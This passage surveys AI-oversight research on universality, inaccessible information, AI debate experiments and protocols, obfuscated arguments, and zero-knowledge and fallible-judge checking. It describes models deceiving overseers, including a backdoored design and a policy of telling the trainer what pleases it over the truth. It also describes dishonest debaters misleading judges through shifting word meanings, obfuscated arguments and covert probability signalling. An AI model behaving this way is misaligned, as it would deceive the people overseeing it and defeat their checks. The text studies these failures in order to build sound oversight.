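In words, whatever the third party learns about what A and C believe, their best guess about X is whatever they expect A's estimate to be. If they hear both estimates, they adopt A's and ignore C's. (Φ has to be simple to define, and Christiano added a continuity condition to avoid paradoxes when X concerns the estimates themselves.)

For example, suppose a road agency's chief engineer is comparing an assisted team with the bridge network. X is 1 if a bridge fails and 0 if it doesn't. The team gives each of 100 bridges a 20% chance of failure. The network's estimates are low for 80 of these bridges and high for the other 20. The table shows how many failures the chief engineer might expect after seeing both sets of estimates.

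| Network's estimate | Number of bridges | Expected failures if the team dominates | Expected failures if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| High | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20 |

In both cases she expects 20 failures in total, so the team's 20% is right on average. But in the last column, a high estimate from the network raises her estimate for a bridge to 16 in 20, or 80%. The left side of the formula is then 0.8 and the right side 0.2, so the network has information that the team lacks.

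The team could fix this by copying the network's estimates. Christiano accepted that people may use an intuition simply because it works, so a good track record is enough to justify using the network's predictions. But dominance has to hold for every X, including quantities that the network never outputs, such as whether the steel has turned brittle. If the network's internal computation implies an answer that people have reason to trust, the team needs to have that answer too.

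### Whose judgement counts

Dominance can hold from one person's standpoint and fail from another's, because the outer E in the formula is evaluated from a particular person's standpoint. Dominance also requires A to know everything that person knows. If the chief engineer is thinking of a random number, the equation fails unless the team knows the number. When a commenter pointed this out, the reply was that a better definition would relax the requirement. Christiano gave a more practical example, in which a company's engineers conclude that their system serves its users well, but the users disagree because they have different beliefs.

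So a proof of universality would show that, from a particular standpoint, there is no reason to expect an AI system's attempts to deceive its overseers to work. It would not guarantee that they never will. For example, if C proposes a computer design with a working backdoor, A should know about the backdoor too. C might still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. If developers search through many systems, they are likely to find a lucky one. Christiano's answer was to treat the whole search as C, so that A also has to know what the search implies.

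Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Christiano's work on universality, noticed a more troubling gap, which is that a convincing argument can be wrong. If a process finds the most convincing argument for each answer, people may trust it over every alternative, including their own judgement. The process would then satisfy the definition even though it misleads them. Shah thought, tentatively, that Christiano hoped to prevent this by limiting each person to a small set of inputs they could handle reliably.

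Christiano expected that people faced with arbitrarily complex inputs would sometimes behave badly, so he wanted to restrict what they see. But a person who can read only short messages can't use know-how that depends on reading longer ones. Under his definition, a team of such people therefore can't be universal from the standpoint of someone without the restriction. He thought this was probably acceptable, but he had no definition that showed why.

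### Perfect debaters and real ones

No fixed team can know more than every possible computation, since there is always a bigger one. Christiano therefore let the overseeing process, which he wrote as A[C], grow with the computation it oversees. He aimed to show that a version of HCH with a budget of kn dominates one with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 3, oversight would take three times as much computing as the computation itself, however large that became. If the multiple grew with the computation, developers who skipped oversight would gain a growing advantage.

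In the idealised version, the debaters play perfectly, so one debate format would work for every computation C of a given complexity. Christiano hoped that a debate with n rounds might dominate any fast computation with n − 1 alternations between "there is" and "for every". This relies heavily on perfect play, which assumes that debaters find the best argument without having to search for it.

Because real debaters have to find the argument, A[C] can also use C itself as a hint in the practical version. Debaters might inspect a record of the computation, refer to individual training examples, or use tools to interpret what the network is doing. They could also share weights and internal activity with the network throughout training, or train jointly with it.

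If the bridge network and the debater shared weights, a single network would output both failure probabilities and arguments for a debate, and gradient descent would adjust the shared weights to improve both. If some layer developed a feature that tracks brittle steel, the debater could use it without having to discover the effect separately. The debater would still have to learn to put the feature into words, and only the judge's decisions would train it to do so.

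This leaves the question of whether the process would be universal if the debaters were perfect, and the separate question of whether sharing weights or interpreting the network is enough to make up for their imperfections. Christiano thought a practical version could be universal only if the idealised one was, and that none of the practical versions he had listed was plausibly universal without some further mechanism. He preferred to work on the idealised case first.

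### Deduction

Christiano then looked for computations that would be hard to dominate. In the first three cases, C tries programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of historical questions, and then applies f to new ones. Training the bridge network is a search of this kind. Since f has a good record, people have reason to trust what it implies, and A can't disregard f just because it is opaque.

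The easiest case is an f that reasons by deduction. It starts from the facts it is given and a few general rules, such as the rules of poker and the rule that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying, and draws conclusions in a few steps. HCH can follow the same steps and see how well the rules account for the historical answers. Bayes' theorem then says how far to believe the rules:

P(rules | answers) ∝ P(answers | rules) × P(rules)

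Suppose the rules start with a probability of one in 1,000 and then correctly predict 20 yes-or-no answers in a row. If the alternative is guessing, the chance of 20 correct predictions is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The odds in favour of the rules therefore rise from 1:999 to about 1,050:1. Once HCH trusts the rules, it can follow the deductions and reach all of f's conclusions.

This would help with the brittle steel in the bridge example. If somebody proposes that salt, cold and repeated light loads together weaken the alloy, the team can check this against records of a million bridges instead of waiting a year for a laboratory test. The records are weaker evidence than an experiment, since bridges exposed to salt and cold may differ from others in other ways, but they could be enough to justify closing the bridge during the test.

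### A model of atoms

In Christiano's second case, f answers questions by running a physical simulation. HCH can again check that the simulation has predicted well and conclude that it is accurate, but the output is hard to interpret. In an extreme example, the simulation tracks every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. It might imply a great deal about what they are doing and how they feel, but its output is only a list of atoms and their positions.

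To relate facts about atoms to concepts people use, HCH needs a rule linking the two, which Christiano called a bridging hypothesis. For a steel span, one such hypothesis might be that a crack is any surface across which neighbouring atoms have moved more than a certain distance apart. HCH could test this by checking whether the simulated cracks appear where inspectors found real ones. A hypothesis that keeps explaining such facts becomes more credible, as the rules about Bob did.

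Someone still has to find the right hypothesis among a vast number of possibilities. Christiano hoped this would not be much harder than finding the simulation. C selected the simulation because it explained high-level facts, so the simulation must already contain part of the link between atoms and those facts. If finding the hypothesis is in fact much harder, the overseer would need far more computation than the system it oversees.

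### Alien reasoning

Deduction and simulation are styles of reasoning that people already understand. Christiano's third case, which he called alien reasoning, covers methods that work well in practice but are much less familiar. His example forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. Property 0 is that the market rises, and properties 1, 2, 3 and so on are other uncertain yes-or-no facts. The program fills in a square table of numbers, or matrix, in which the entry A(i, j) stands for the probability that properties i and j are both true. The entries must obey certain constraints, including these:

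- If property i is known to be true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j), because i and j are both true exactly when j is.
- If i and j together imply k, then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k).
- Any weighted sum of the properties has a square whose expected value is at least zero, because squares are never negative.

Of all the matrices that fit the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. It then outputs A(0, 0) as the probability that the market will rise.

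The calculation is easy with only two properties. If property 1 is certainly true, then A(1, 1) = 1, and the two entries that link it to the market both equal p, the probability of a rise. The determinant is p × 1 − p × p, or p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. So with no other information, the program gives a sensible 50%. With thousands of properties, nobody could follow the calculation, and nothing in the matrix identifies the row that stands for, say, a coming bank failure.

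One can give a kind of argument that this method should produce accurate beliefs, but Christiano didn't think an overseer could rely on it. The argument might be much harder to find than the method, and a version people could understand might be much longer than the method. Other successful methods may have no such argument at all, leaving the overseer with only a record of good predictions. The overseer could fairly easily learn from that record that the forecasts are reliable, but would find it hard to work out what the other rows mean and whether to believe them.

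Christiano suggested that a careful Bayesian reasoner might manage this by comparing two explanations of the program's success. One is that the procedure happens both to respect known facts about the world and to forecast well. The other is that, once the rows have the right meanings, matrices with larger determinants describe the world better. The second explains both observations at once, so it may be simpler. If so, the reasoner will come to believe the rest of the matrix too. Christiano called this speculative and said he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning to apply to the problem.

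Christiano was more hopeful about systems that design other systems. Suppose f invents a new method g and adopts it after very little testing. An overseer who knows everything f knows will also know why f expects g to work, and can start from there to understand g. He worried most about opaque computations that people trust only because they have worked. An example would be the network's pattern across thousands of bridge readings, which matches no cause anyone can name.

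### Inaccessible information

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) considered the same problem in terms of training. He imagined a model that predicts very well what Alice will say next. Developers can check its predictions against what she says. The model may predict well because it represents what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check the model's reports about her thoughts in the same way.

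Information is accessible if people can check it, either directly or using other accessible information. It can also be accessible through transfer, because the simplest model that correctly answers questions people can check may also correctly answer some that they can't. For example, a model trained to predict events a day ahead might also correctly predict events a month ahead if it works by simulating physics accurately. Information is inaccessible if no combination of checking and transfer leads to it.

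Christiano was unsure how far transfer would go. A model of Alice's thoughts would not automatically describe them in words, since that takes extra machinery. But the model might already have done much of the work of answering the question, with only the last step missing. In another of his examples, people can check whether a machine will break tomorrow by waiting, but damage to one of its parts may be hard to observe. His example most relevant to debate is the difference between a convincing argument and a correct one.

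A commenter pointed out that even when transfer works, people may be unable to tell a model that has transferred correctly from one that has not. They would then have the right answer without a good reason to believe it.

Human intuition is similar. Someone may be sure that a colleague dislikes them, that a piece of software will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another, but be able to offer little justification beyond the fact that such intuitions have usually been right. Scientific theories are sometimes also justified by a record of good predictions, but they are usually simple enough for people to state and examine. Christiano was more worried about complicated intuitions, because choosing those that best fit the data begins to resemble machine learning.

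Christiano thought people could not do without inaccessible information. He compared trying to do so to running a company entirely on experiments with easily measured results. The company would use up whatever it didn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its software. AI systems that could plan with inaccessible information would have an advantage over people who couldn't. The danger would be greatest if the systems' goals were easy to specify in accessible terms, because people's own aims depend on facts that are hard to check, such as whether someone is manipulating them.

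### The policy of pleasing the trainer

Developers might try to get at inaccessible information by training the model to talk about it. They could reward correct answers wherever they can check, and require the remaining answers to be plausible and consistent with each other. Christiano compared two policies that this training might produce. The intended policy uses the model's knowledge of Alice to explain what she is thinking. The other, which he called the instrumental policy, replaces every question with a different one: what answer would most please the person doing the training? (The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report develops a related idea, the human simulator.)

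The instrumental policy may well be simpler than the intended one. It only needs to make this substitution and can then use the model's existing ability to predict people, whereas the intended policy has to learn how to translate the model's knowledge into words. If the model is weak, the instrumental policy does badly because it predicts badly what the trainer wants to hear. Once the model can predict people well, the instrumental policy should do at least as well in training as the intended one, because it can give true answers whenever the trainer is able to check them.

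A model that gives whatever answers the trainer will approve may even earn more approval than an honest one. If the truth looks wrong to the trainer on three questions out of 100, the honest model earns approval for 97 answers and the other model earns it for all 100. If the trainer made no such mistakes, the two would earn equal approval, and the developers would still have little control over which one they got.

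Christiano considered several possible solutions. If weak models answer honestly, developers might use each version to check the next and so keep the behaviour from changing abruptly. Even a crude understanding of a model's internal workings might be enough to distinguish honest answers from answers meant to please the trainer. He also hoped that pleasing the trainer would take more computation, because the model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. One commenter doubted that the difference was large, because an honest model also has to consider what the trainer is looking for when it chooses which true statements to make and how much detail to give.

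Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably could not solve the problem on their own. At some point the trained system would need information that the tree of assisted people never produces, and distillation cannot pass on an answer the tree never gave. He saw this gap as a concrete example of what he had earlier called an obstruction. But he knew of no other approach that did better in theory, and he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy available. It at least dealt with more obvious gaps between people and AI systems, such as differences in speed and experience.

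### Newton's laws and other replies

Alex Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, illustrated the problem by imagining a society that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its researchers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' movements accurately. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, but can't read any law off millions of weights. So they train the network to give explanations too, and reward those that are short and plausible. Because the researchers don't know the law of gravity, they can't reward the network for stating it correctly, and the training favours whatever explanations they find believable.

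Flint took this as an argument against building AI systems by search, in which developers set up a test and let an algorithm look for anything that passes. People design aeroplanes and railways by understanding how the parts work, and he thought AI developers should make more use of design. Christiano agreed that the success of design elsewhere was encouraging, but said search was working far better in AI. He hoped AI systems might one day become designers themselves. Another commenter noted that even a carefully designed learning program becomes partly opaque once it has read a book, because its designers did not write what it learned.

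Another objection is that the planetary network may not have learned Newton's laws. Flint presumed that it must in some sense have discovered them, as the most compact way to predict the planets. One commenter called this unrealistic, since ancient astronomers predicted movements in the sky without them. If the network uses another method, even a perfectly honest explanation of it would not include the law of gravity the researchers hoped to find. Researchers have since tested what networks trained on orbits learn. A similar doubt applies to Alice, because there may be no single correct description of what she is thinking.

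Shah thought inaccessible information was important but deceptively hard to reason about. He often thought of AI safety as approximating what a person would say after considering a question for a very long time. This assumes that human reasoning stays reliable well beyond the point where anyone has checked it, which is itself a kind of transfer. Shah thought AI systems might well inherit that reliability. In that case the danger would come mainly from systems that reason well but pursue the wrong goals, and less from facts that people can't access.

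A later review in the comments on Christiano's post was more pessimistic. Debate uses accessible information about what would convince a judge, and amplification uses accessible information about what a person would conclude with a certain amount of time and help. Both are proxies for what people really want to know, which is how to achieve their goals. A system with a simpler goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can apply everything it knows to that goal directly. The reviewer expected an inherent trade-off between safety and performance, in which any method of unlocking inaccessible information would either create a new weakness for an AI system to exploit or make the safe system less capable. The alternative was to secure a period when people had very capable safe systems and nobody had deployed dangerous ones, and to use it to build defences. Nobody has proved that the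 trade-off exists, and Christiano called his own argument informal and saw a reasonable chance that somebody would find a way through one of its gaps.

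## Arguments too long to check, and debate rules meant to handle them, from 2020

Debate works only if the honest side can find the flaw in a false argument. The 2018 theorem guaranteed this by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power. A team at OpenAI had people debate each other to see what happens with ordinary debaters. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months of that work.

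### Debates between people

Two people who understood a physics problem took the place of the AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required careful thought but little mathematics. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown a systematic advantage for honesty.

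At first the debaters wrote freely, but this didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with another question. Dishonest debaters also gained a lot by choosing how to frame the problem. Once the judge had accepted a misleading framing, a series of individually true statements could lead to the wrong answer, and the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking the framing.

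The researchers left out one promising question, about how slinkies (coiled-spring toys) behave. Videos show exactly what slinkies do, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater can only point to evidence that a claim is true and cannot explain why it is true. Their experiments therefore excluded the kind of knowledge that the bridge network has when only its record supports its warning.

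### Dishonest tricks and new rules

The researchers replaced free text with a fixed structure. Both debaters write at the same time, and each supports an answer with two to four short claims. Each then objects to the other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the dispute is very narrow. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

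Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list further problems and the rules they adopted in response:

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Steered the debate away from weak points | Each round deals with a single disputed claim |
| Made true claims with a misleading overall implication | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a small part of their score |
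| Overstated confidence | The score rewards accurate probabilities instead of wins |
| Changed the meaning of a word when challenged | Debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of each other |

The scoring rule deals with a problem that arises even when both debaters know the same facts. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest one wins 98 times out of 100. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two. Over 100 debates, the dishonest debater loses more than eight points overall, so overstating confidence is no longer a winning strategy.

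Cross-examination deals with ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air. If it means the ice alone, its displacement may increase, but it does not follow that the total displacement does. If it means both, the claim about sinking is false, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the latest challenge.

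Under the new rule, the honest debater can question copies of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copies do not know which part of the argument was later attacked, so they cannot adjust their answers to fit. If the copies consistently give one meaning, the honest debater attacks the claim that is false under that meaning. If they give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can produce such a copy of a language model by deleting the later messages from its input. People can't be copied, so the researchers suggested using a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate, or going back and replaying it.

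In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long to write out. A debater can commit to such a solution by consistently answering questions about any part of it. Like the PSPACE result, this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

All these rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

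Suppose Bob argues in 100 steps that a bridge is safe, and the conclusion depends on every step. Each step looks 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Alice knows from other evidence that the bridge is unsafe, so at least one step must be wrong. Suppose exactly one is. If Alice picks a step at random for the judge to check, she finds the mistake 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees a correct step and Bob wins.

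Now suppose that Bob's argument is sound and Alice is lying. She can make the same objection, that any of the 100 steps might be wrong. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who defends it, another who disputes it, and one checked step that turns out to be correct. The judge could distinguish the two cases by checking more steps, but would have to check 90 of the 100 to have a 90% chance of finding the mistake, which is hardly less work than reading the whole argument.

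Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments. Bob has to defend a false claim, that the bridge is safe. He picks a fact that he and Alice both consider about 50% likely, such as that the bridge still has its original bearings, and makes two claims:

1. The bearings are original.
2. If the bearings are original, the bridge is safe.

In formal logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So the second claim is false if the bearings are original, and the first is false if they are not. Alice knows one claim is false but not which. Bob can split each claim again in a similar way, using a new uncertain fact each time. Every round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and Alice has one chance in 1,024 of choosing the false one.

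The researchers constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The honest arguments looked much like them. One honest argument, only partly written out, already contained about 30 claims. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

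The problem also arose by accident. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the distances were unequal, and she could not find the mistake in that argument. A judge might have preferred the simple argument about perpetual motion, but would then have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

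One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's reasons for thinking so may be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one way of setting up a question will get messy and another will not, but be unable to justify this to a layperson.

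Amplification has the same weakness. A tree of assistants may split a question into parts that the assistants can't answer. Unless people unpack the whole tree, they can't always tell it from one that splits the question well.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with their own resources. In complexity theory, this reduces debate from NEXP to MA, a class of problems in which one side writes a proof of manageable length and a checker, who may use random numbers, verifies it. People could still trust an argument short enough that they would find a flaw by checking, or one robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong.

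They also distinguished knowledge gained by reasoning through a series of steps from knowledge gained by generalising from data. Debate is meant to verify the first kind. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a conclusion even if the expert cannot write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, which covers arguments that a debater can write out in full. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of the computation that leads to her answer. Some steps are mechanical, and others require human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, each debater needs a number of steps proportional to T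 log T. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

This solves the 100-step problem if Bob can predict what a person would say about each step, because he can then read all 100 steps of Alice's argument and find the wrong one. The theorem therefore assumes that debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and that people would accept the argument if they had time to go through all of it.

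People don't always agree with each other, so the researchers also designed a version in which each judgement is a probability:

1. Alice states the probability that a rater would answer yes at the next step.
2. The debaters together draw a random number, which neither can control, and Alice uses it to record a yes or a no with that probability.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks that Alice has broken the rules, for instance by stating the wrong probability.
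4. If he does, the judge puts that question to raters many times, and Bob wins if the share of yes answers is too far from Alice's figure.

In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because she expects 75% of raters to find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, raters need to look only at that study.

This version requires that small changes in people's judgements do not change the conclusion much. Let O be the raters' actual judgements and O′ any slightly different set. For some constant K, the computation M must satisfy:

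|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

K is large for the 100-step argument. If raters are 99% sure of each step instead of certain, the probability of the conclusion falls from 100% to 37%. A change of one percentage point in each judgement moves the conclusion by 63 points, so K must be greater than 63. The number of judgements the protocol needs grows with K², which is more than about 4,000 here, while checking every step would take only 100. The protocol saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

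Even when K is 1, the published rules require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step (taking the logarithm in their formula as natural), because the judge has to detect a difference of one part in 600. These constants come from a mathematical proof, and a practical version might need far fewer ratings.

The protocol suits the arithmetic slip on page 400 of the bridge design. It could also help with the brittle steel once someone has proposed the cause, because the theory allows a computation to use outside evidence, such as a laboratory result, as well as human judgement. For the unexplained pattern, Alice could write out the network's calculation, but no rater could tell how any line of it relates to whether the bridge will stand. She could instead list the network's track record on similar bridges and let Bob challenge any entry. The judge could then trust the record, but would learn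 nothing about the pattern behind it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable AI systems may perform computations that have no human-checkable version of manageable length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains how this can happen even when the AI system's own version is short. For example, if the length of the human-checkable version grew with the cube of the length of the AI version, a computation of 10,000 steps would take a trillion steps in human-checkable form. The debaters would then have to break the problem into smaller and smaller parts and explore only one path through them, which would bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

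### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and co-authors proposed prover-estimator debate to handle such recursive debates. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim and does not have to say which is false. To win, the prover has to show that an estimate is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

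Suppose Bob is the prover and uses his 100-step argument with one hidden mistake. Alice gives each step a probability of 99%. Together, these estimates give the conclusion a probability of only 37%, so Bob has not established it. He needs to point to a step where Alice's estimate is wrong by enough to matter, but he doesn't know where the mistake is either. Not knowing this helped him under the earlier rules, but now it hurts his case.

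The same reply works against an honest prover. If all 100 steps are correct, Alice can still give each a 99% probability of being correct, and Bob must convince the judge that the right figure is 100%. Few judges could detect such a small difference. The theorem therefore includes a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. Under that condition, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

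An argument that needs only 90 of its 100 steps to hold would be stable. If each step has an independent 99% chance of holding, the probability that fewer than 90 hold is less than one in 100 million. Such an argument is much like the robust kind that Barnes and Christiano had said people could trust. How much the new protocol helps depends on how many important truths have a stable argument in their favour, which nobody knows. One reader admired the formal result but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that split problems into parts. Another suggested that the only remaining difficulty is that some honest arguments will fail to convince. That would be a safer kind of failure, but people would still miss part of what the system knows.

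The unexplained bridge pattern may satisfy the stability condition, because no single reading matters much. But at the end of the debate, a person has to judge one small claim, for instance that a particular vibration reading makes a collapse slightly more likely, and the only basis for that judgement is the network's record.

*Debate is efficient with your time*, the 2026 follow-up by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, does not help here because it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any flaw. It only reduces the judge's reading time. Confirming the bridge network's calculation would also not show that its prediction is right.

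### Checking one system without an opponent

Debate needs an honest opponent to point out the flaw, whereas classical theorems show that a weak checker can verify some very long computations by questioning a single powerful system. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems fail when the computation depends on human judgements that the checker can obtain only by asking for them.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a 2025 result that no quick method of checking a single system works for every computation of this kind. The case behind the result resembles the 100-step argument. A company claims that some molecule passes every test in a long series, and the result of one test gives no information about the others. A checker who repeats only a few tests can easily miss the one the molecule failed.

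There are two known ways round this limit besides debate. One, from another 2026 paper that Chiesa and colleagues discuss, is to check only robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the outside answers is wrong. If a conclusion survives any errors in up to 5% of the answers, a dishonest system has to falsify more than 5% of them to change it, and 90 random checks will catch at least one false answer about 99% of the time. Robustness serves much the same purpose here as stability does in prover-estimator debate, and an argument that fails if any one step is wrong is not robust.

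Chiesa and colleagues develop the other way, in which whoever supplies a judgement or measurement attaches a digital signature that nobody else can forge. For example, a laboratory would sign its result for the brittle steel. The AI system could then give a short proof that its conclusion follows from validly signed answers, without needing an opponent or a robust argument. This saves time for the checker but not for the signers, who still have to supply every answer the argument uses. The method also doesn't help with questions for which nobody has a reliable answer to sign.

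The paper's main result is a proof that some conclusions based on outside judgements can't be verified, even with debate, without revealing the confidential data behind them. The signed version prevents this disclosure, provided people trust the signer.

### Judges who make mistakes

Doubly-efficient debate treats people's judgements as the standard of what is correct, while Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a person who makes mistakes when checking. Their protocol has one language model and one reviewer, who asks for details and checks them. The reviewer accepts the claim when enough checks have passed and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

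One example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks exactly one. Checking one requirement at random exposes the conflict 1% of the time. To limit the chance of accepting this schedule to 5%, the organiser needs 299 random checks, even if every check is done perfectly.

With so many checks, even a small error rate can greatly weaken the theorem's guarantee. If the schedule has no conflicts but the organiser carries out each check correctly only 99% of the time, the chance of completing all 299 without a mistake is about 5%. The theorem then guarantees at most that chance of accepting the schedule. At 99.99% accuracy per check, the guarantee rises to about 97%. Going through all 100 requirements once would be less work than doing the 299 checks.

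Some problems allow a much better check. To test whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a reviewer can multiply the original tables and the claimed answer by the same random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, wherever the mistake is, so it passes five independent tests at most one time in 32. In an example with assumed difficulty levels, Zhang and colleagues found that five random checks met their targets for both kinds of error, while doing the multiplication directly with the same effort did not.

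So the value of splitting a review into small checks depends on whether each check is likely to reveal a flaw anywhere in the argument, which is unlikely when the argument is obfuscated. The theorem also requires known limits on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the reviewer makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations only with language models in both roles, so their work doesn't estimate how reliable people are. Nobody could supply the limit on false claims for the bridge network's unexplained pattern without already knowing how far to trust the network.

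### A winning move and the only winning move

The theorems about debate show that honesty is a winning strategy, but not that it is the only one. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Alice with a true claim is likely to win against any Bob, and an honest Bob is likely to defeat any Alice with a false claim. The theorem does not cover debates in which both are dishonest. If Bob stops checking Alice's steps, she can win with a careless argument and earn the same reward as for a careful one. The theorems therefore do not settle whether training leads to honest play.

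Cross-examination adds a complication because a debater does best when its answers agree with those of its own copies but are unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same network. Barnes and colleagues thought that such a game might have no stable outcome.

Even honest debaters may have many ways to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wants to win but also has another aim. It can choose which true claims to make and how to frame and order them. In a debate about whether a bridge will fail, one debater might win with evidence of rust that also suggests the maintenance contractor was negligent. If the contractor was not to blame, the judge would reach the right verdict about the bridge but form a false belief about the contractor from true statements.

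Holland and colleagues demonstrate a more technical form of this in doubly-efficient debate. The judge rules against Alice only if a probability she states is wrong by more than a certain margin. Within that margin, she can state every probability slightly too high to signal one thing or slightly too low to signal another. The shifts are tiny, but the total information they carry grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and it roughly quadruples if the shifts double in size.

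As a partial remedy, the researchers have the opponent also look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This limits what Alice can get away with but gives the judge more work. Their analysis measures how much information the debate reveals, whether or not the judge notices it, not how far anyone is misled.

The same freedom lets a debater leave things out. If rust alone is enough to win, Alice has no reason to mention that the steel is also brittle, even if she knows it is. To learn everything the network knows about the bridge, people would have to ask further questions, and would need some idea of what to ask.

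### Learning from verdicts

Most of this theory is about whether a judge can check an answer, and assumes that the debaters already know it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that debate is supposed to be a training method. In their model, the debaters know a range of ways the judge might decide, but not which one the judge uses. After each debate they see the verdict, but never the true answer.

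Lechner and colleagues construct cases in this model where debaters who try to defeat each other can never learn the right answers, but debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments whose verdicts will help them learn, while debaters who only want to win have little reason to. Because the cases are specially constructed, they don't show that competition usually does harm.

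In this model, wrong verdicts by the judge can also cause many times as many mistakes by the learner. For any constant d greater than 1, the best learner can master some problems with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. With d equal to 10 and 50 wrong verdicts, this is on the order of 500 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes need not grow much faster than the number of wrong labels. In debate, even a judge who is rarely wrong might therefore produce a system that is wrong much more often.

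Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly in computing power, as the debate theorems assume. They think it unlikely that any physical computer can efficiently solve the hardest cases of the problems those theorems cover. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve a problem that is intractable in general. They suggest it can do this because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. Likewise, the bridge network's advantage over engineers would come mostly from its records of a million bridges, and an engineer without those records would lack that advantage even with unlimited time to calculate.

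## The 2021 argument that gradient descent learns some things more cheaply than science

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues assumed that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all work, setting aside problems such as obfuscated arguments and judges' mistakes. They argued that people might still not learn what an AI system knows, because gradient descent may pick up some facts with far less computation than people would need to discover them, however good their AI assistants are.

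### The SmartVault

The main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many moving parts that can work together to stop a thief. No person could operate them all well, so an AI system does. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and outputs the video the camera would then record. The system considers many sequences, uses a reward model to estimate how much people would like each predicted video, and carries out a sequence that scores well.

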